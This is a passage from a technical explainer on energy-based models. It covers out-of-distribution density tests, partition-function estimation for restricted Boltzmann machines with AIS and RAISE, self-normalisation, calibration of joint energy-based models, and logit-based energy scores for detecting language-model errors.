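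### Testing for typical density

The other repair keeps a single model but rejects inputs whose density is either too high or too low. Nalisnick and colleagues compare an input's energy with the average over the training data and flag the input if the difference is large. In the Gaussian example, the energies of samples average 1,536 with a standard deviation of 39. The washed-out image has an energy of 384, which is 29 standard deviations below the average.

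The test is meant for batches of images from one source. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten. It flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, even with 150 images in each. For a flow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the energies of faces and of CIFAR-10 photographs overlapped so closely that no threshold could have separated them.

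The test assumes that unfamiliar images have unusual energies, but they may not. The all-grey image with one pixel value changed to 55.4 has an energy of 1,536, the average for the Gaussian, yet no sample from the Gaussian would look like it. The test's result also depends on the coordinates, because in coordinates that make the density uniform, every input has the same energy and passes.

### How the repairs have fared

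Kim and Yoon compared these methods on ten pairs of datasets, using one type of flow. The table shows the AUROC for five of them.

| Trained on / unfamiliar | Density alone | Background model | Compressor | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
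| MNIST / Fashion-MNIST | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.97 |

All three repairs help with house numbers, the case that prompted them, but each does worse than the plain density on at least two other pairs. Kim and Yoon used the same amount of random replacement for every background model, whereas Ren and colleagues tuned it, so the second column may understate how well that method can perform.

Bomatter and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with typicality scoring 0.790 on house numbers but 0.421 on faces. The faces' energies were close to the CIFAR-10 average and less spread out than those of the CIFAR-10 photographs, so the faces looked more typical than the familiar images. Their own method runs the flow backwards to turn an image into noise, then checks whether the thousands of resulting numbers look like independent draws from a bell curve. This check would detect the grey image with one extreme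 pixel. The method scored 0.946 on house numbers and 0.671 on faces, but it also flagged some familiar photographs with large plain backgrounds.

Other recent gains come from modelling the density of something other than pixels. Ding and colleagues fitted diffusion models to the features that pretrained networks compute from an image. Over four sets of unfamiliar images, the average AUROC was 93.2% with features from a network called DINOv2 and 63.8% with those from another, MAE. Unlike the second camera, these networks discard information, so the comparison involves more than a change of coordinates. But the density was estimated the same way for both networks, and how well it worked depended on the features.

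Knowing Z gives the comparison of two densities a definite meaning. The CIFAR-10 flow is far more likely to generate an image within some tiny distance, in pixel values, of a typical house number than within the same distance of a typical photograph. But familiarity concerns the probability of a whole kind of image, and the flow assigns almost no probability to house numbers as a kind. Measuring that probability requires deciding which images count as the same kind, and a normalised density does not determine this.

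## Comparing Boltzmann machines by estimating their partition functions

A normalising flow has a partition function Z of 1 by design, so we can compare two flows by the average log-probability they give to new images. To compare two energy-based models this way, we usually have to estimate Z for each. Researchers have studied this problem closely in restricted Boltzmann machines.

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) has two layers of units, each either on (1) or off (0). The visible units v hold the data, such as the pixels of a black-and-white image, and the hidden units h represent patterns in the data. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but units in the same layer do not connect. The energy is

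E(v, h) = −Σ Wᵢⱼvᵢhⱼ − Σ bᵢvᵢ − Σ aⱼhⱼ

where W holds the weights of the connections, and b and a are biases that favour particular units being on or off. The probability of an image is the sum of exp(−E(v, h)) over all settings of the hidden units, divided by Z. Because the hidden units do not connect to each other, that sum splits into a product with one factor per hidden unit:

Σ exp(−E(v, h)) = exp(Σ bᵢvᵢ) × Π (1 + exp(aⱼ + Σ Wᵢⱼvᵢ))

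Minus the logarithm of this product is the energy of the image alone, E(v), which a computer can find almost instantly.

Z is much harder to compute, because it also sums over images. With 784 pixels and 500 hidden units, there are 2^1284 combinations of pixel and hidden-unit values. Using the same trick to remove the pixels from the sum still leaves one term for each of the 2^500 settings of the hidden units, or about 3 × 10^150 terms. A computer that handled 10^18 terms per second would need about 3 × 10^132 seconds. With 20 hidden units there are only about a million terms, few enough to compute Z exactly, so researchers use such small models to check their estimates.

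### Lower energy, lower probability

The log-probability of an image is

log p(v) = −E(v) − log Z

A model can therefore give the test data a lower energy than another model does and still give them a lower probability. Suppose the data consist of one pixel, which is on in the test set.

| | Energy of "on" | Energy of "off" | Z | Probability of "on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −5 | −7 | 1,245 | 12% |
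| Model B | −1 | 1 | 3.09 | 88% |

Model A gives the test pixel's correct value an energy four units lower than model B does. But model A gives the wrong value an even lower energy, which raises its partition function, Z. Comparing the two models therefore requires the ratio of their partition functions.

### Annealed importance sampling

We can estimate Z by drawing samples from a simple distribution and weighting them. For model A, we can pick "on" or "off" with equal probability and record exp(−E), which is 148 for "on" and 1,097 for "off". The average is 622.5, and multiplying it by the number of states, two, gives the correct Z of 1,245. This fails for images of digits, because random pixels almost never form the images that contribute most to Z.

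Annealed importance sampling (AIS), which Radford Neal proposed in 2001, gets from the simple distribution to the difficult one in many small steps. Salakhutdinov and Murray (2008), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Deep Belief Networks*, applied it to RBMs. Their starting point is an RBM with all weights at zero, whose Z has a simple formula and whose pixels are independent. A number β then rises from 0 to 1, and the energy changes gradually from that of the simple RBM to that of the trained one. Each run works like this:

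1. Draw an image from the simple RBM and set the run's weight to 1.
2. Raise β slightly. Divide the image's unnormalised probability at the new β by its value at the old β, and multiply the run's weight by the result.
3. Update the image at the new β by sampling the hidden units given the pixels, then the pixels given the hidden units.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1.

The average weight over many runs estimates the ratio of the two partition functions, and multiplying it by the simple RBM's Z estimates the trained RBM's Z. No step requires the partition function of an intermediate model. Salakhutdinov and Murray used 14,500 steps and placed 10,000 of them between β = 0.9 and β = 1. They chose the spacing in trial runs to make the final weights vary as little as possible.

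They trained their RBMs on MNIST digits by contrastive divergence (CD), a fast approximation to likelihood training. CD gets the model's samples by altering training images in a few sampling steps. The table gives results for three RBMs with 500 hidden units, with energies calculated from the other two figures. The number after "CD" is the number of steps, which for CD25 rose from 1 to 25 during training.

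| Training | Average energy of test digits | Estimated log Z (± 3 standard deviations) | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD1 | −224.6 | 350.15 (349.77 to 350.42) | −125.5 |
| CD3 | −174.6 | 280.09 (279.76 to 280.33) | −105.5 |
| CD25 | −364.9 | 451.28 (450.97 to 451.52) | −86.3 |

CD1 is better than CD3 by 50 units on raw energy. When we include Z, CD3 is better by 20 nats (units of natural logarithm), so it typically gives a test digit about 500 million times the probability that CD1 does. The reversal in the one-pixel example therefore also happens in trained models.

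The estimates also reversed a ranking based on how the samples looked. A simpler model, a mixture of 500 pixel patterns, produced better-looking digits than CD3, but its average log-probability on test digits was lower, at −137.6. Salakhutdinov and Murray attribute the better-looking digits to overfitting.

Each estimate in the table took about ten minutes. For three small RBMs whose Z could be computed exactly, two estimates of log Z were within 0.2 of the true value. The third was 256.52 instead of 255.41, and its error bar was so wide that subtracting three standard deviations from the estimate of Z gave a negative number.

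Narrow error bars can also miss the true value. Salakhutdinov and Murray used AIS to directly estimate the difference in log Z between two of the small RBMs. They got 24.49, with a range of 24.19 to 24.93 at three standard deviations, but the true difference was 24.18, just below that range. They suspect that the sampling never reached some groups of probable images.

### Why an underestimate of Z flatters the model

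AIS is unbiased, which means its estimates of Z are correct on average, but the logarithms of those estimates tend to be too low. Suppose one run in 1,000 gets a weight of a million and every other run gets a weight of 1. The true average is about 1,001, and its logarithm is 6.9. With 100 runs, there is a 90% chance that none of them is the rare kind. The estimate is then 1, its logarithm is 0, and the error bar has zero width because all the weights are equal. If one rare run occurs, the estimate jumps to about 10,000.

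Since log Z is subtracted in the log-probability, an estimate of log Z that is 6.9 too low makes every image's log-probability 6.9 too high. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2014) point out in *Accurate and Conservative Estimates of MRF Log-likelihood using Reverse Annealing* that an unbiased estimator of Z has a probability below e^−b of overestimating log Z by more than b nats, but that underestimates have no such limit. An overestimate of more than 5 nats, for example, has a probability below 0.7%. Errors of tens of nats have occurred, although competing models often differ by about one nat.

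Their alternative, the Reverse AIS Estimator (RAISE), starts from a test image and runs the annealing backwards:

1. Sample the hidden units given the test image.
2. Lower β step by step from 1 to 0, updating the image each time with the AIS updates in reverse, until it has "melted" into a sample from the simple distribution.
3. Multiply the ratios of unnormalised probabilities along the way into a weight, and average the weights over many runs.

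RAISE averages the weights from its runs to estimate the probability of the test image rather than Z. If the runs miss a rare large weight, that probability comes out too low, so the usual error now makes the model look worse than it is. But RAISE needs separate runs for each test image, while AIS estimates Z once. Burda and colleagues ran RAISE on 100 test digits and used the energies of the full test set to correct for the choice of those 100.

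They tried both methods with a uniform starting distribution and with one in which each pixel is on as often as in the training data. The table shows average log-probabilities for three RBMs with 500 hidden units. PCD is a version of contrastive divergence that continues its sampling chains from one training step to the next.

| Training | Uniform start: RAISE / AIS | Pixel-average start: RAISE / AIS |
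|---|---|---|
| CD1 | −150.78 / −106.52 | −124.77 / −124.09 |
| PCD | −101.07 / −99.99 | −101.26 / −101.28 |
| CD25 | −88.51 / −86.42 | −86.39 / −86.35 |

With 100,000 intermediate steps, AIS gives the same CD1 model a score of −106.52 or −124.09, depending only on where it starts. The higher score is wrong by at least 17 nats. Someone who ran only AIS from a uniform start might not notice, because the estimates can appear to level off as the number of steps grows. Comparing AIS with RAISE exposes the problem, because their estimates differ by 44 nats.

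A simple rule for comparing two models is to prefer the first if its RAISE figure is higher than the second's AIS figure. PCD beats CD1 by this rule even with the uniform start (−101.07 against −106.52), although the size of its lead is uncertain. With the better start, the lead is about 23 nats.

RAISE gives a conservative estimate for the "annealing model", the distribution of images that AIS produces after a limited number of steps. The annealing model can fit the data better than the RBM does, so RAISE is not a strict lower bound for the RBM itself. For example, one CD1 model put 93% of its probability on a single setting of its 20 hidden units. The annealing model was more varied, and RAISE gave −164.11 when the exact value was −164.50. For a deeper Boltzmann machine trained on handwritten characters from many alphabets, RAISE was too high by at least 6 nats.

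### What the hardness result rules out

Long and Servedio (2010), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines are Hard to Approximately Evaluate or Simulate*, considered RBMs with n visible and n hidden units, all with values of −1 or 1, and no biases. No weight is larger than ψ(n) in absolute value, where ψ is a function that grows faster than n. They proved that, if P ≠ NP, there is a constant ε > 0 such that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate Z to within a factor of exp(εψ(n)) for all these RBMs.

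P ≠ NP is the widely believed conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Because ψ(n) grows faster than n, the theorem also rules out a guaranteed factor of exp(Kn) for any fixed K. The same limits apply to estimating the probability of a given input.

A second theorem shows that if RP ≠ NP (a similar conjecture about algorithms that use randomness), no polynomial-time algorithm can construct, for every such RBM, an efficient sampler whose probability for each event is within 1/12 of the RBM's.

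In the worst case, comparing the partition functions of two RBMs is no easier than estimating one of them. A method that could always approximate the ratio of two partition functions could also approximate the partition function Z of any RBM, by comparing it with an RBM whose weights are all zero and whose Z is easy to compute.

These theorems are about the hardest RBMs as n grows, so they don't rule out a method that works on every RBM that training produces in practice. Long and Servedio suggest that real RBMs may have smaller weights than the proof requires. Z for an RBM is also always computable in principle, unlike the partition function that Lin and McCarthy constructed, and it is easy to compute exactly when there are few hidden units. But accurate estimates on small or typical RBMs don't guarantee that the next estimate will be accurate, so an independent check such as RAISE is worth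 the extra computation.

### Better starts and better paths

AIS remains in use, often with the uniform start, as in *The Hidden Markov Ising Model with Exogenous Covariates* (2026). Recent work has improved both the start and the path. *Mean field initialization of the Annealed Importance Sampling algorithm* (Prat Pou, Romero and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting from independent units whose averages resemble those of the trained RBM. The method estimates the pixels' averages by drawing random settings of the hidden units, turning on each pixel for which "on" has the lower energy, and averaging the resulting images. It estimates the hidden units' averages in the same way from random images, so it needs no training data.

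Prat Pou, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Phase Transitions with the Annealed Importance Sampling Algorithm*, tested this start on an MNIST model with 20 hidden units, whose exact Z they could calculate. They divided all energies by a temperature T. As T falls, the kind of image that has most of the probability changes abruptly near T = 1, the temperature used in training. AIS from a uniform start missed this change and kept producing the wrong kind of image at lower temperatures. AIS from the new start detected the change with the same number of runs and steps.

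In *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2024), Béreux, Decelle and colleagues replaced the rising β with the successive versions of the model during training. An RBM that starts training with all parameters at zero has a known Z, and each update changes the energies only slightly, so these versions can serve as the intermediate steps. This path also avoids some of the abrupt changes that occur when only the temperature varies. On RBMs with at most 20 hidden units, estimates updated throughout training were consistently closer to the exact values than those from ordinary AIS with either kind of start. Someone who has only the finished model cannot use this method, and its estimates for larger models cannot be checked against exact values.

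### Learning the constant during training

Another approach is to make the constant part of what the model learns. In noise-contrastive estimation, which Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, the model learns to tell real examples from artificial ones drawn from a noise distribution q with known probabilities. If there are equally many of both, the log-odds that x is real are

−E(x) − c − log q(x)

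where c is one extra number that training adjusts along with the energy. Suppose that a real pixel is on 75% of the time and a noise pixel 50% of the time. The correct odds that a pixel is real are then 0.75/0.5 if it is on and 0.25/0.5 if it is off. To match them, exp(−E(x) − c) must equal 0.75 and 0.25, which sum to 1, so c must equal log Z. With energies of −5 and −3.90, for example, c has to be 5.29. Adding 50 to both energies lowers the correct c by 50, so the loss still leaves the energy level free but determines the probabilities.

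According to *On the accuracy of self-normalized log-linear models* (Andreas, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2015), the learned constant c is guaranteed to approach the true value eventually. How quickly it does so depends on the noise. If the noise looks nothing like the data, the classifier is almost always right for a wide range of values of c, so the examples do little to identify the correct value.

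A language model that predicts the next word has a separate Z(x) for each preceding text, so learning a constant for each is impractical. Developers have instead trained models with every Z(x) assumed to be 1, and found that the actual values come close to 1. Another method adds a penalty of α(log Z(x))² to the usual loss. Both are forms of self-normalisation, which lets a program use raw scores as log-probabilities without summing over the vocabulary. *Self-Normalization Properties of Language Modeling* (Goldberger and Melamud, 2018) compares the two methods and proposes a hybrid.

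Self-normalisation uses the freedom that the offset-and-scale test identified. A sufficiently flexible model can give each input an offset of log Z(x), which makes its new Z equal 1 without changing its probabilities. A simpler model may be unable to represent that offset. Andreas, Rabinovich and colleagues give an example with two possible answers and three inputs, in which log Z depends on the sizes of w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂. These sizes are all equal only if both weights are zero, and then the model gives each answer 50% for every input. Their theory and experiments indicate that self-normalisation reduces accuracy only slightly when a model is nearly certain about every input or undecided about every input, but can reduce it a lot when the model has to be nearly certain about some inputs and undecided about others.

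Andreas and Klein (2015) proved in *When and why are log-linear models self-normalizing?* that if log Z is close to zero on enough training examples, it will probably be close to zero on new examples from the same source. This suggested computing Z for only some of the training examples. To test this, they trained a language model on about 10 million words, applying the penalty to a tenth of the examples and varying its strength, and used the model in a translation system. A higher BLEU score means that a translation matches human ones more closely.

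| Penalty strength α | Average size of log Z on new text | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 9.7 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 16.9 |

With a weak penalty, the translations were useless. The loss rewarded high scores for the correct words but did not compute Z for most examples, so little stopped all the scores from rising. A translation system also adds up scores for words that follow different texts, and the offsets of those texts do not cancel when it compares two candidate translations. The strongest penalty brought Z closest to 1 but made the translations worse. Applying the penalty to every example instead of a tenth of them gave the same BLEU of 20.0 and took about ten times as long to train.

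Even at the best setting, log Z averaged 1.5 in absolute value, a factor of 4.5 in probability. The scores were consistent enough to help choose a translation, but they could badly mislead someone who read them as word probabilities.

### Adding the energies of two models

Estimating Z or fixing it in training removes the offset between two models' energies, but not a difference in their scale. That difference in scale matters when a system adds the energies of separately trained models, such as one that scores a translation's accuracy and another that scores its fluency.

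Suppose such a system has to choose between candidates P and Q. Model 1 uses β = 1, so its energy gap of 2 gives odds of 7.4 to 1 for P. Model 2 uses β = 0.1, so its energy gap of 10 gives log-odds of only 1, or odds of 2.7 to 1 for Q.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Plain sum | Sum after multiplying by each model's β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The plain sum favours Q by 8 units, or odds of about 3,000 to 1 at β = 1. Model 2 determines this result because its numbers are larger, even though it is the less certain of the two. With each model on its proper scale, P is favoured by 2.7 to 1. The gaps that Hopf and colleagues' models assign to different proteins have a similar problem.

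LeCun and colleagues advise turning each model into a normalised distribution first. This helps only if each conversion uses a β that calibrates that model. If both use β = 1, normalising leaves model 2's gap at 10.

Even with correct scales, adding energies multiplies the two models' probabilities, which treats them as independent evidence. If both models learned the same mistake from the same data, the sum counts it twice. The product also needs a new partition function. In the example, the properly scaled models give P probabilities of 0.88 and 0.27, and they give Q probabilities of 0.12 and 0.73. Dividing P's product by the sum of both products, about 0.32, gives P a combined probability of 0.73. For two RBMs with hundreds of units, that sum has too many terms to compute, and knowing each model's own Z does not provide it. A system that only has to choose between candidates can avoid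 the sum by fitting a weight for each model on held-out examples with known answers. These weights also reduce double counting if it shows up in those examples.

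## Turning energy into calibrated confidence in joint energy-based models

Held-out examples with known answers can set the weights for adding two models' energies, and they can also show how often an answer with a given energy gap is right, which turns the gap into a confidence. Another approach is to train the energies to need less correction afterwards. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) did this for image classifiers. Its joint energy-based model (JEM) uses a classifier's logits to model the images as well as the labels. JEM's confidence was much better calibrated than an ordinary classifier's, but the improvement was in the class probabilities, not in the energy of the image.

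### How modelling the images fixes the offset

A JEM defines the probability of an image x together with a label y as

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

where f_y(x) is the logit for that label and Z covers all images and labels. Adding up the labels gives p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, with the same E(x) that Liu and colleagues later used as an energy score for any trained classifier. The difference is in the training. A JEM learns by maximising

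log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The first term is the usual cross-entropy objective, which does not constrain the offset c(x) that can be added to all of an image's logits. The second term constrains this offset, because adding it lowers the image's energy by c(x) and raises its density relative to every other image's.

Suppose only two images exist, and A makes up 75% of the data and B 25%. To fit these frequencies, exp(−E(A)) must be three times exp(−E(B)), so B's energy must be log 3 ≈ 1.10 higher than A's. Energies of 2 and 3.10 satisfy this, as do 52 and 53.10, because adding 50 to both energies multiplies both exponentials and their sum, Z, by the same factor. The model can therefore no longer shift each image's energy separately, but it can still add the same constant to all of them.

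The energy then measures how common an image is, not how likely its label is to be right. A common kind of image can still be ambiguous between two labels.

### What approximate sampling leaves open

Like other likelihood training, JEM training avoids computing Z by using images sampled from the model. To get a sample, Grathwohl and colleagues usually take an image from a store of 10,000 earlier samples and apply 20 steps of Langevin dynamics.

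In exact Langevin dynamics, the step size determines the amount of noise. JEM's step size would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, for pixel values between −1 and 1. Grathwohl and colleagues used 0.01 and acknowledge that the result is no longer a valid sampler. By the standard formula, this ratio of noise to step size corresponds to an inverse temperature β of 20,000, whereas the loss is based on β = 1. Even a very long run would therefore favour low energies far too strongly. Training still works against offsets, but the energy gap between two images need not equal the logarithm of how many times more common one is than the other.

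Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models*, trained JEM twice on CIFAR-10 with the original sampler, changing only the random seed. The best accuracy at the compared checkpoints, 92.88%, almost equalled the original 92.9%. The energies were much less reproducible:

| Run and epoch | Accuracy | Average energy, CIFAR-10 | Average energy, house numbers | AUROC |
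|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run, 105 | 92.88% | −0.259 | −0.205 | 0.568 |
| First run, 115 | 92.49% | 0.026 | −0.214 | 0.497 |
| Second run, 105 | 92.43% | −0.147 | −0.062 | 0.580 |
| Second run, 120 | 92.45% | −0.203 | −0.081 | 0.608 |

The unfamiliar house numbers had a lower average energy than the CIFAR-10 photographs at 8 of the 14 checkpoints that Knopov examined, and a higher one at the other six. The true density of CIFAR-10 can't rank the two sets both ways, so the ranking must be wrong at some of these checkpoints. Both training runs later broke down, as did two more that used a different sampler. In the two runs whose last epoch was logged, accuracy fell to between 12% and 24%.

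Later methods try to make the training more reliable. *No MCMC for me* (2020) replaces the Langevin steps with a learned sampler. Energy discrepancy, a loss that needs no samples from the model, compares the energy of each real example with those of randomly altered copies. In theory, the loss is lowest when the energy equals −log p(x) plus a constant. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022) keeps the sampling but improves other parts of the training, and reports an AUROC of up to 0.98 for its energy on house numbers, compared with 0.67 for the original JEM. Better training can evidently make energies more useful, though AUROC measures only how well they rank the images.

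### Which number became better calibrated

Grathwohl and colleagues tested calibration on CIFAR-100 by comparing JEM with the same network trained only to predict labels. JEM was slightly less accurate, at 72.2% against 74.2%.

They measured calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we group predictions with similar confidence, find the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size. For example, suppose a classifier gives 60 images 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives another 40 images 60% confidence and gets 65% right. The differences are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

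*Generative Max-Mahalanobis Classifiers for Image Classification, Generation and More* (2021) lists calibration errors on CIFAR-100 of 22.32 points for the ordinary classifier and 4.87 for JEM. If the ordinary classifier's error was all overconfidence, its average confidence was about 97% while its accuracy was 74%.

This test uses softmax confidence, in which Z and any constant added to all of an image's logits cancel. The experiment therefore tested the gaps between the logits of one image, not whether an image with energy −5 is more likely to get the right label than one with energy −3. The input term can affect the class probabilities only through the weights that both terms train.

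The table shows the ECE, in points, of networks trained with and without the input term. The figures for tabular data come from *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues, 2026).

| Data | Labels only | JEM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 24 small tables | 14.6 | 7.7 |
| 5 large tables | 1.9 | 4.2 |

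JEM improved calibration where the ordinary network was badly calibrated and slightly worsened it where the network was already well calibrated. d'Hondt and colleagues suggest that on small datasets the input term acts as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. They took few other precautions against overfitting, such as stopping early or penalising large weights, and one of these might have achieved part of the gain with less computation. With energy discrepancy instead of sampling, the errors were 12.1 points on the small tables and 1.5 on the large ones.

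On CIFAR-10, later versions of JEM reduced the calibration error further, to 2.35 points in *JEM++* (2021) and 2.04 in *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*. Reducing this error may not require generating good samples. *Non-Generative Energy Based Models* (2023) describes a variant that cut the calibration error of an ordinary classifier by a factor of 7.5 on CIFAR-100. It took 15 hours to train, compared with 85 for JEM and 7.5 for the ordinary classifier.

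Grathwohl and colleagues point out that JEM needs no extra data for calibration. But they compared it with a classifier whose confidence had not been corrected, so the comparison doesn't show whether JEM is better calibrated than one corrected with a few hundred labelled examples.

### From an energy gap to a frequency

That correction works for any energy-based model, including one whose loss gives its gaps no meaning as odds. It takes three steps:

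1. Collect cases that played no part in training and have known answers. For each, record the gap between the winner's energy and the runner-up's, and whether the winner was right.
2. Fit a curve that predicts how often the winner is right from the size of the gap.
3. Check the curve on new cases that played no part in fitting it.

Suppose that the second step gives

P(correct) = σ(0.8 × gap − 0.4)

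where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model. A gap of 2 then corresponds to σ(1.2), or a 77% chance of being right, and a gap of 0.1 to σ(−0.32), or 42%. If we had instead read the gaps as log-odds between two candidates with β = 1, we would have got 88% and 52%. The fitted figure can fall below 50% because the winner and the runner-up may both be wrong. Fitting an S-shaped curve of this kind is called Platt scaling.

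Temperature scaling is simpler still because it refits only the temperature T, which is 1/β in the Gibbs formula. It chooses the value that maximizes the probability of the correct answers in the held-out cases. A single temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident on some cases and underconfident on others.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a larger gap never means a lower chance of being right. Suppose that four equally large groups of cases, in order of increasing gap, are right 45%, 70%, 66% and 92% of the time. The third group is right less often than the second, so isotonic regression merges the two and gives both 68%. The method can fit any rising curve, but it needs more data than a method that fits only one or two numbers.

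A reliability diagram shows how well any of these corrections works on new cases. It groups answers by confidence and plots the share of right answers in each group against the group's average confidence, so a well-calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. If answers with 77% confidence are right only 70% of the time, their point lies below the diagonal. Small groups make the diagram unreliable. With 100 answers near 77%, chance can move the observed share by about 8 points either way.

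A low ECE is also not enough. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 95% chance of being right and half have a 55% chance. Stating 75% for every answer gives an ECE of zero but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is 0.188 for the constant 75% and 0.148 for the true probabilities, where lower is better. d'Hondt and colleagues use the Brier score instead of ECE in their overall ranking because, on average, only the true probabilities give the lowest Brier score.

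If the curve passes these checks, we can say that about 77% of answers with a gap near 2 are right, among cases like those used to fit the curve. This percentage describes the group as a whole. We could often estimate the chance that a single answer is right more accurately by using more information than its gap.

### Energies from a language model's logits

Several recent methods address a practical version of this problem by using energies computed from a language model's logits to detect its wrong answers. Their scores rank answers by how suspect they are, without a fitted curve.

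*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness of semantic entropy. That method samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. If a language model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is zero and the answer looks safe. Ma and colleagues found that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. Their score instead averages the negative logits of the tokens in a group's answers.

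With one language model, this raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 71.6% to 76.1% on a set of Chinese questions and from 69.6% to 74.8% on a set of English ones. With another model, the AUROC rose from 77.4% to 80.2% on the Chinese set and from 75.1% to 81.0% on the English set. On questions with unanimous answers, where semantic entropy can do no better than 50%, the AUROC was between 58.9% and 66.7%.

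In *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026) compare the logit of the chosen token with the log of the summed exponentials of all the logits at the next step. Both can serve as minus the energy of the text so far, so Minut and colleagues argue that the two should be equal, and call the difference spilled energy. If the logit for "Rome" is 21 and the log of the next step's sum is 18, the spilled energy is 3.

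The table shows the AUROC for detecting errors, averaged over nine benchmarks. The third column shows results for other researchers' method, which trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the language model's internal activations. These results are also averaged over training the probe on each benchmark in turn.

| Language model | Asking the model if its answer is true | Raw logit | Trained probe | Spilled energy |
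|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 54.9% | 56.9% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| LLaMA-3, instruction-tuned | 51.3% | 54.6% | 64.2% | 73.2% |
| Mistral | 51.4% | 49.5% | 62.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 55.9% | 63.4% | 65.6% | 77.5% |

Spilled energy did best of the four and needed no training. It depends on finding the tokens that contain the answer itself. Without that step, the average AUROC was about 24 points lower, partly because punctuation and the first words of sentences often cause false alarms.

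The names of these scores make the reason they work seem clearer than it is. Cross-entropy doesn't determine the overall level of the logits at each step of a text. Adding 5 to all the logits after "Rome" changes no probability, but it changes the spilled energy from 3 to −2. Training therefore gives no reason to expect the spilled energy to be zero. Ma and colleagues' score has the same problem, and they assume for simplicity that the partition function is the same at every token. As with the token energies of EBTs, the levels may still be informative in practice.

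A natural test would be to compare each score with the ordinary log-probability of the same tokens, which no offset can change. Neither paper's main comparison includes this test. Ma and colleagues compare their score only with semantic entropy, and Minut and colleagues use an unnormalised logit baseline. The results show that energies from logits beat several established methods, but not that they contain information missing from the probabilities.

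*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) avoids the offset by using the entropy of the token probabilities. The method passes the average and maximum entropy over an answer through a reference distribution to make scores comparable across language models and tasks. Across eight benchmarks and ten models, it detected errors better than any other method that needs only one answer and its logits.

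*Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibrate" in yet another sense, for moving a language model's hidden states towards lower energy before the model writes an answer. This can make the answers more accurate and consistent, but it doesn't match any stated confidence to how often the answers are correct.

### When the curve stops holding

A curve fitted on one kind of input can fail badly on another, as the language-model results show. Minut and colleagues also tested the marginal energy, the energy score computed at a single step. For the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3, one version had an AUROC of 97.6% on a set of HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. On IMDB, where the task is to judge whether a film review is positive, the same version scored 14.4%, so wrong answers usually looked safer than right ones. A second version scored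 85.6% on IMDB and 30.7% on the HotpotQA questions. The energy was informative on both tasks, but in opposite directions, so a curve fitted on the HotpotQA questions would usually have given wrong answers on IMDB higher confidence than right ones.

Trained probes had similar trouble. One trained on IMDB scored 96% there and 55% on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. But with labelled examples from the right task, the probe beat spilled energy on five of the nine benchmarks, so such examples are worth collecting. *HalluField* (2025) reports that how well its energy-like measures separated right answers from wrong ones also varied with the language model's sampling temperature.

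A reranker's confidence also depends on the set of candidates. If the curve above comes from pools of distinct solutions, and a language model then writes its best solution twice in slightly different words, the gap to the runner-up might shrink from 2 to 0.1 and the confidence from 77% to 42%, although the answer is no less likely to be right. The winners of larger pools also have more extreme energies. A curve fitted to randomly chosen solutions would include few examples this extreme, so it could easily overstate how often those winners are right, especially with a scorer like Skywork-Reward, whose picks on GSM8K were worse than random ones.

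A curve can also be right on average and wrong for every group within the data. If two thirds of the problems with a gap near 2 are algebra, with 90% right, and one third are geometry, with 51% right, then 77% are right overall, and a curve that assigns 77% confidence looks perfect on the reliability diagram. A user who asks only about geometry would get 77% confidence in answers that are right about half the time. Energy levels can differ between groups for reasons unrelated to correctness. Grathwohl and colleagues found that JEM's densities clustered around different averages for different classes. Of the images it generated, the 100 with the highest density were all cars, and within each class the highest densities went to objects on white backgrounds. Checking the curve separately for each important group would reveal such differences, if each group has enough labelled cases.

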